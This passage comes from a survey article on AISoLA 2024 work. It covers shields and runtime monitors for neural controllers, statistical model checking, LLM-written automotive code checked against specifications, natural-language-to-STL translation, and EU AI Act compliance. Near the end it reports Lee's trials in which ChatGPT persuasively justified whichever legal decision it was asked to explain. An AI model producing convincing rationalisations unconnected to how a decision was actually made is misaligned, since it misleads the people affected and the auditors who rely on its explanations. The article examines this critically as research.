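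In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turn the method into an automatic tool and acknowledge this problem. They check the finished shields by simulation. A controller that had learned only to avoid effort never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 simulated runs of two minutes. One that learned under a shield hit the ball about 35 times per run and never failed. They conclude, with 99% confidence, that the shielded controller's probability of failure is at most 0.053% per run.

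If the 720 two-minute stretches in a day were independent, that bound would still permit a 32% chance of failure within the day. The reductions in size and time from better coordinates carried over to the new tool, which built a shield for the ball with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds. In the original coordinates, it had needed 1.43 million cells and 218 seconds.

### Runtime monitors

A shield needs the state as a short list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity. A driverless car has to use a neural network to get those numbers from its cameras, and nobody can lay a grid over all possible images. If the network classifies the road as empty when a pedestrian is on it, the shield will let the car accelerate.

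A runtime monitor can detect a problem with a network's answer, but unlike a shield, it relies on another component to act on the alarm, perhaps by braking. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that run alongside a network and check its inputs, internal activity or outputs.

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) point out that watching only a network's output is risky, because the network can be wrong with high confidence. They combine two monitors that compare the activity of the network's neurons with their activity in training. One checks each neuron separately, and the other checks combinations of values. Suppose two neurons were always both near 0 or both near 1 during training, and a new image sets one to 0.1 and the other to 0.9. Each value is normal by itself, so only the monitor that checks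 combinations will raise an alarm.

In the assured autonomy track, Bartocci and Essbai (2024) covered monitoring as a form of anomaly detection in *A Comparison of Monitoring Techniques for Deep Neural Networks*. Monitors are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what they should catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) distinguishes between inputs unlike the training data and inputs that the network gets wrong. These differ because a network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and usually misclassifies some of its training images.

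*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. This is closer to what matters for safety, but it requires a test set of known mistakes, and engineers worry most about the situations they didn't think to include. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), a replication study, found that approaches were difficult to compare because metrics weren't clearly defined, and concluded that sound techniques for safety-critical uses would take more work.

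Any comparison of monitors has to include false alarms as well as detections. Suppose a network is wrong about 1% of images, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers. In 10,000 images, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 errors and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be genuine. A car processing ten images a second would get an alarm roughly every two seconds. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through.

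A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs therefore guarantees very little. When it raises no alarm, the input resembles the training data by the monitor's measure, but the network may still be wrong.

Monitors that compare a system's behaviour with a written specification give more definite results. If the specification requires an underwater robot to always have enough charge to surface, a monitor with a correct battery reading can report exactly when the robot violates it. But the monitor checks only the current run, and its report may come too late. *Monitoring Safety and Reliability of Underwater Robots* (Varshosaz and Wąsowski, 2025) uses runtime monitoring to check a set of safety properties on simulated robots, partly to demonstrate how hard such properties are to check.

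Detecting a problem is of little use if an underwater robot can't act on it. In *Risk aware AI makes underwater robots more reliable*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, Wąsowski says reliability mostly means that a robot can recover by itself "when no human can control or monitor it".

### How many simulations are enough?

Statistical model checking can estimate a failure rate for the whole system, which neither a monitor nor a shield built from samples provides. The estimate comes from the proportion of simulated runs that satisfy the specification. According to AISoLA's description of the track, this technique is generally much faster than other formal verification techniques and closer to current practice in industry.

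The number of runs comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Let p be the true probability that a run satisfies the specification, and let p̂ be the proportion that did so in n independent runs. Then for any error ε:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The user chooses ε and also δ, the acceptable probability of missing by that much. The right-hand side has to be at most δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2nε² ≤ ln(δ/2), and so:

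n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 40 is about 3.689. Dividing this by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number, to 38,005. Reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence multiplies it by 100, to over 1.8 million.

The number of runs given by the formula doesn't depend on the model's size or on whether the controller is a neural network. A model with ten billion states needs as many runs as one with ten, though each run may take longer. The guarantee is weaker than that of exhaustive model checking, because up to 5% of the estimates may be off by 0.01 or more, and the user can't tell which ones.

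### A robot that drops its block

The papers dblp lists for the track range from bit-flips in security-critical code to models of interacting agents. In one, Marco Lampacrescia, Michaela Klauck and Matteo Palmas added statistical model checking for robots to Storm, an established model checker. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) then applied the extended tool to an assembly robot that moves blocks. A behaviour tree, a diagram of checks and actions, determines what the robot does next.

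The specification required the robot to move the block successfully or, if the move failed, to start its recovery routine within a time limit. The tool estimated the probability of this at 0.499, with an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The recorded runs showed that the estimate was low because the robot checked whether the block had fallen only before it began the move. In the model, the block fell from the gripper half the time. The engineers replaced one node in the tree so that the robot kept checking during the move, and the estimate rose to 1.

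Henkel and colleagues take the second result as confirmation that the controller works as expected. But their settings support only a weaker conclusion, since a true probability just above 0.99 would be within the permitted error. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

They gain speed. Checking the assembly robot took less than a second. For another task, where a robot searches for goals on a grid, they compared their tool with one that explores every state. The exhaustive tool was faster on grids up to size 110, but its running time grew exponentially with grid size, while theirs grew linearly.

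### Rare failures and adaptive stopping

An error of 0.01 is useless for a system that should fail less than once in a million runs. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, that probability must be at most 0.05 when p is exactly one in a million:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731

So it takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At one second each, that is 35 days on one processor, though the runs are easy to divide among many processors. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. The general formula, with an error of one in a million, would require about 1.8 trillion runs.

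That formula requires so many runs partly because it has to cover the worst case. The outcomes of a yes-or-no test vary most when p is 0.5, where the variance p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.001 the variance is about 250 times smaller, so far fewer runs are enough, but nobody knows p at the start. With an adaptive stopping rule, the program updates its estimate and margin of error after each run and stops when the margin is small enough.

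Each repeated check adds another chance of stopping because of a chance result. In *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, Parmentier and Legay divide the permitted error probability, δ, among the checks. Check number t gets δ/(t(t + 1)), so for δ = 0.05 the first three checks get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the program runs. Their theorem turns any suitable Hoeffding-type inequality into a stopping rule.

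For a rare event, with the probability, the error and δ all set to 0.001, the fixed formula requires 3.8 million runs. In tests, AdaSelect, an older adaptive rule that ignores the variance, needed about 20 million. EBStop, an existing rule that uses the variance, needed 230,000, and the new rule needed 120,000. With all three values set to one in a million, the fixed formula requires 7.3 trillion runs, while EBStop needed 350 million and the new rule 200 million. EBStop did better when the probability was large compared with the error.

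Most of the saving therefore comes from using the variance, which the older EBStop already did. The further 43% is less certain. The inequality behind the new rule contains the true variance, which depends on the probability that the program estimates. EBStop's margin uses the sample variance and allows for the uncertainty in it. Parmentier and Legay describe no such allowance for their rule, and report how many runs it took but not how often its answers were wrong.

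Even 200 million runs may be too many, so engineers can also change how they simulate. In importance splitting, they break a rare failure into more likely stages. If one run in a thousand leads to a near miss, and one near miss in a thousand leads to a crash, they can estimate each probability with thousands of runs and multiply the two. Importance sampling makes failures artificially common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Parmentier and Legay expect both methods to work better than a stopping rule alone, and they suggest combining them with one.

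### The simulator's own mistakes

All these runs take place in a simulator. If the simulator leaves out a way for the gripper to jam, 18 million runs will miss it just as 18,000 would. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the differences between model and world that troubled Lee.

Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that engineers don't know a robot's exact surroundings when they design it, and they list support for more complex environment models as future work. Their tool partly addresses the problem by reading the behaviour tree directly from the robot's software, which reduces the modelling done by hand, but people still have to model the individual skills and the surroundings.

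This helps more with finding faults than with estimating failure rates. The assembly robot's fault was in the tree, which the tool had copied exactly. A real robot with that tree would fail to notice a block that fell during the move, however often blocks fall. But the figure of 0.499 comes from the modellers' assumption that the block falls half the time. With a drop rate of 2%, the same fault would have given about 0.98.

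Parmentier and Legay's algorithm works however the samples are produced, so engineers testing a driverless car could use real trips as samples instead of simulated ones. But the mathematics requires the trips to be independent and the conditions to stay the same, and roads, weather and software all change. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trips without a failure, and engineers would have to start counting again after any software update that changed the car's behaviour.

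## Where the requirements come from: engineers, users and the law

Proofs, shields, monitors and simulations all compare a system with a specification that somebody has to write. If the specification is wrong, a careful check only makes people more confident in the wrong behaviour. Contributors to AISoLA 2024 took their specifications from engineering documents, instructions to robots and legislation. In each case, the hard part is turning ordinary language into something a program can check.

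### Code written from specifications

The organisers of the AI-assisted programming track asked what role specifications, tests and documentation should have once language models write code. According to Ahrendt and colleagues, the growing use of language models to construct and analyse software motivated the track. An ambitious version of AI-assisted programming, set at the truck maker Scania, has engineers write only the specification.

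*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposes a pipeline called spec2code. A language model writes a C program from a specification, a compiler checks that the program is valid C, and a verifier tries to prove that it meets the specification. If either check fails, the pipeline returns the error messages to the model for another attempt or uses them to train it further. The pipeline is meant to replace the programmer, and to make testing unnecessary because the verifier guarantees that the code meets the specification. The experiment left out the feedback and the training, so the model had one attempt at each program.

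They chose three modules of 150 to 400 lines from Scania's production software. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, one activates the brake lights, and one switches on backup power steering. Each module had a one-sentence summary of its purpose, a set of detailed requirements in English, and formal conditions that people had derived from the English by hand. For the brake lights, one detailed requirement became roughly this condition:

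(state is normal or limited emergency) and (voltage is not low) ⇒ brake lights enabled

The verifier, Frama-C, divides such conditions into smaller goals and tries to prove each one. Patil and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo each of the seven combinations of the three kinds of specification, so each language model wrote seven programs per module. Of the 42 programs, 35 compiled, and Frama-C proved all the goals for 12.

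| Module | GPT-4 Turbo: compiled, fully proved | GPT-3.5: compiled, fully proved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fluid warning | 7, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Brake lights | 7, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Power steering backup | 7, 5 | 6, 5 |

No program written from the one-sentence summary alone passed. Including the formal conditions in the prompt didn't always help, since the only brake-light program to pass came from the English requirements. But each combination was tried only once, so such differences could easily be due to chance.

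Newer language models would probably pass far more often, so the differences among the programs that passed are the more lasting result. Patil and colleagues compared the five successful power-steering programs from GPT-4 Turbo, found that they fell into three groups that were not equivalent to each other, and concluded that the specification allowed more than one interpretation. The comparison tool can miss an equivalence when two programs have very different structures, so there may be fewer than three distinct behaviours.

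The brake-light condition shows how that can happen. It requires the lights to be enabled in certain circumstances, but taken alone it would also allow them to be enabled all the time. A human programmer knows what brake lights are for and would fill the gap without noticing it. Spec2code depends on a complete specification, which Patil and colleagues judge to be rare in industry. They leave open whether completing one would take more work than the language model saves. Until somebody answers that, giving up testing seems unwise, because a test drive can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write down.

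### Instructions for robots

Robots make the translation problem harder because the person giving the instructions may know nothing about formal methods. A common target language is signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses conditions on quantities that change over time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and a subscript or bracket gives the time limits. The instruction "reach the goal within 30 seconds and always stay half a metre from obstacles" becomes:

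F[0,30] goal ∧ G(distance ≥ 0.5)

Now suppose that the translator puts one bracket in the wrong place:

F[0,30](goal ∧ G(distance ≥ 0.5))

In this version, the distance condition applies only from the moment the robot reaches the goal. A robot that passes 10 centimetres from somebody's leg after 12 seconds, reaches the goal after 25 and then keeps its distance has disobeyed the instruction but satisfied the formula. A verifier could correctly prove that its controller meets the specification. A runtime monitor built from the same formula would raise no alarm, and statistical model checking would count the run as a success. The agreement between the three methods would look like strong evidence, even though all three used the same mistaken formula.

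Even if the brackets are in the right place, someone has to decide what "distance" means. If it is measured from the centre of a robot 60 centimetres wide, the formula permits a gap of 20 centimetres.

Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL*, try to prevent such errors by asking the user questions. Their tool, DialogueSTL, splits a sentence into verb phrases and connecting words. It matches each verb phrase with a basic condition, such as "the lamp is on", and each connecting word with a logical operator, then lists the formulas it can build from these pieces. "Turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" produces nine formulas. The tool asks whether the order matters, and if the user says yes, three remain. It also asks for missing details such as time limits.

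The tool uses a demonstration of the task to choose among the remaining formulas. It assumes that people don't do more than necessary, so the right formula has to accept the full demonstration and reject every incomplete part of it. For example, if the user turned on the lamp and then picked up the cube, turning on the lamp can't have been enough.

This might not catch the misplaced bracket. If the user guides the robot to the goal along a path well away from all obstacles, both versions of the formula accept the full path and reject any part that ends before the goal. To tell the versions apart, the user would first have to suspect the problem, then demonstrate a path that passes too close to an obstacle and still reaches the goal.

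Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested the tool in a simulated grid world on paraphrases of twelve commands. It produced exactly the expected formula 72% of the time, compared with 20% for DeepSTL, an earlier translator that they retrained on their data. It correctly translated every paraphrase of "open the door and then charge yourself", 58% of those for a command to go somewhere and pick up a cube, and none for the two conditional commands, such as closing a gate if it is open. This is a serious weakness because many safety rules are conditional. A program that always answered correctly played the user in these tests, whereas real users would sometimes misunderstand the tool's questions.

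An exact match with the expected formula doesn't guarantee the intended meaning either. For "turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the experiment counted this formula as correct:

F[0,12](lamp on U[0,8] holding cube)

U means "until". The formula requires a moment in the first 12 seconds from which the lamp stays on until the robot is holding the cube. But a robot could pick up the cube after 3 seconds and turn on the lamp after 6, still holding the cube. At 6 seconds both conditions are true, so the "until" is satisfied immediately and the formula accepts the wrong order. A better translation would require the robot to hold the cube eventually, but not before the lamp is on.

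Work on DialogueSTL began before the stronger language models came out, and Mohammadinejad and colleagues say preliminary evidence suggests that these models translate well. Researchers still don't rely on them completely. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the instructions, but people who know formal methods check the results. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that returns several formulas with scores when a sentence has several readings. That seems better than returning one formula and hiding the ambiguity, although somebody who understands how the formulas differ still has to choose one.

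### Transparency, human control and sustainability

The requirements in the responsible AI track start out vaguer, because they come from words such as "transparent" and "responsible". *Transparent Transparency* by Deborah Baum, Kevin Baum and colleagues, which researchr lists for the track, develops a scheme for understanding transparency requirements. A demand that a system be transparent is too vague to check. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, a rejected applicant may want to know what would change the decision, while an auditor may want error rates for different groups. A report that satisfies the auditor could be useless to the applicant. A usable requirement must therefore specify who needs which information, and for what purpose.

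"Human control" has the same problem. Jurriaan van Diggelen, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and Hussein Abbass wrote about team design patterns for meaningful human control of military AI. A team design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in how people and machines share work. For example, a machine might have to wait for an operator to approve each action, or it might go ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within ten seconds. Both could be called human control, but only the second lets the machine act while the operator is distracted.

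Choosing a pattern turns a principle into rules that engineers can model and verify, but it doesn't settle whether the operator has enough time and information to make a real decision, which is presumably what "meaningful" means.

Ina Schieferdecker's keynote covered environmental requirements. According to the abstract on AISoLA's website, she examined how to measure and minimise the environmental impact of AI systems, and ended with a "Rising Star" system that developers would use to share their environmental and social goals and to report their indicators and measurements in an open, standardised way. Standard reports would let buyers compare systems, which is hard when every company chooses its own measure. But reporting alone does not set a limit. A developer could accurately report very high electricity use, so a rating needs to distinguish good reporting from low impact.

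### How a developer finds their legal duties

The EU's AI Act is the most important attempt to make such requirements binding. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, explain it to software professionals through yes-or-no questions that lead developers to their duties. For a program that ranks job applicants, such questions go roughly as follows:

1. Is it an AI system? It is if it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A program that only follows rules written by people is not.
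2. Does the Act cover it? The Act covers systems on the EU market, including those from developers elsewhere. It exempts systems that are exclusively military or solely for scientific research, so designers of military AI have to find their requirements elsewhere.
3. Is the use banned? Ranking applicants is legal, but inferring people's emotions at work is banned except for medical or safety reasons.
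4. Is it high-risk? A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act. Recruitment is on the list.
5. Who is responsible? The company that develops the program and sells it under its own name is the "provider" and has most of the duties. An employer that uses it is a "deployer" and has fewer.

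Some duties apply even if the system is not high-risk. For example, people generally have a right to know that they are talking to a chatbot.

In a press release on the news service idw, Hermanns calls the Act a successful attempt at reasonable and fair regulation. The questions are manageable, but programmers face a difficulty after the fourth one, because the requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, are not precise enough to serve as specifications for a verifier. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and their delay is one reason the EU has changed the timetable.

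### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that postponing the requirements should let companies have the standards before the requirements apply.

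| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also add two prohibitions, which start on 2 December 2026 according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it for this, when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. This is another requirement without a numerical threshold, so developers have to decide what counts as "adequate".

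The EU narrowed what counts as a "safety component" when classifying AI systems as high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on somebody has a safety function, but software that only shortens waiting times doesn't. This makes the classification clearer but gives considerable weight to the provider's own description of the product.

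The Act now applies even less directly to AI in machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved the machinery regulation to Section B of the Act's Annex I because applying both laws together might cause overlaps. Equivalent requirements for products in Section B are to come through the laws for each sector. A developer of factory robots who followed Hermanns and colleagues' 2024 guide would now go wrong at the fourth question.

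A smaller change affects nearly everyone who works with AI. Organisations now only have to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

### Monitoring as a way to comply

Some of the Act's requirements concern what happens while a system is in use, so a proof completed before release cannot satisfy them. In *Runtime Verification and AI*, Christian Colombo, Gordon Pace and Dylan Seychell consider how runtime verification could help with the practical challenges of regulation. The table lists the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and what a runtime monitor could plausibly contribute.

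| Article | Requirement | Possible use of a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A continuing process to find and reduce risks | Reports failures that occur in use |
| 10 | Suitable data for training and testing | Very little, since developers chose the data earlier |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Very little |
| 12 | Automatic logs of relevant events | Produces much of what is needed |
| 13 | Instructions that include the system's limits | Detects use outside those limits |
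| 14 | Effective human oversight | Raises alarms and records the response |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Detects falling accuracy once the right answers are known |

Monitoring still requires someone to translate the law. Suppose an employer decides that effective oversight means a person reviewing every rejected application within three days. In temporal logic, with time in days, that is:

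G(rejected → F[0,3] reviewed)

A monitor can check this from timestamps. But if the reviewer confirms every rejection after two seconds, the formula is satisfied without any real oversight. This is the automation bias that worried the programming track's organisers, and Article 14 also names it. The employer could set a minimum time for each review, though a slow reviewer may not be paying attention either. Runtime verification can provide good evidence that people followed a procedure, but much weaker evidence that the procedure achieved its purpose.

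### Lee's objection to a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision seriously affects them and is based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. Edward Lee, whose keynote contrasted certainty with intelligence, thinks it would be a mistake to enforce such a right. He argues that language models, like people, are good at inventing reasons for any decision. He and Moez Ben Haj Hmida, a visiting scholar, gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to explain various possible decisions. It could usually justify whichever one they chose. Lee expects enforcement would lead companies to train language models to produce convincing explanations, which would make AI systems' decisions harder to contest.

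He doesn't say how many cases the trials covered or how he judged whether an explanation was convincing. The result is still believable, since lawyers routinely argue either side of a case. But ChatGPT was justifying hypothetical decisions, so the trials show only that a persuasive explanation isn't evidence of how a decision came about. That is a reason to check explanations, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement to give them.

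Article 86 gives people a right to specific information, not just a convincing story. As Hermanns and colleagues point out, deployers have to explain the AI system's role in the decision. The article also covers the main elements of the decision. If a bank says that an employee made the final choice, the logs can show whether the employee ever disagreed with the system. If the bank says that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, an auditor can double the income in the application and rerun the system with everything else unchanged. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Christel Baier wants this kind of counterfactual comparison for verification results.

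The auditor's test doesn't require listing a trillion arithmetic operations, which Lee rightly says would explain nothing. It does require access to the system, which a rejected applicant doesn't have, and it must be repeated many times if the system's answers vary from run to run. So the right to an explanation depends on regulators or courts that can order such tests. If they accept any fluent paragraph as a "clear and meaningful" explanation, Lee's prediction will probably come true.
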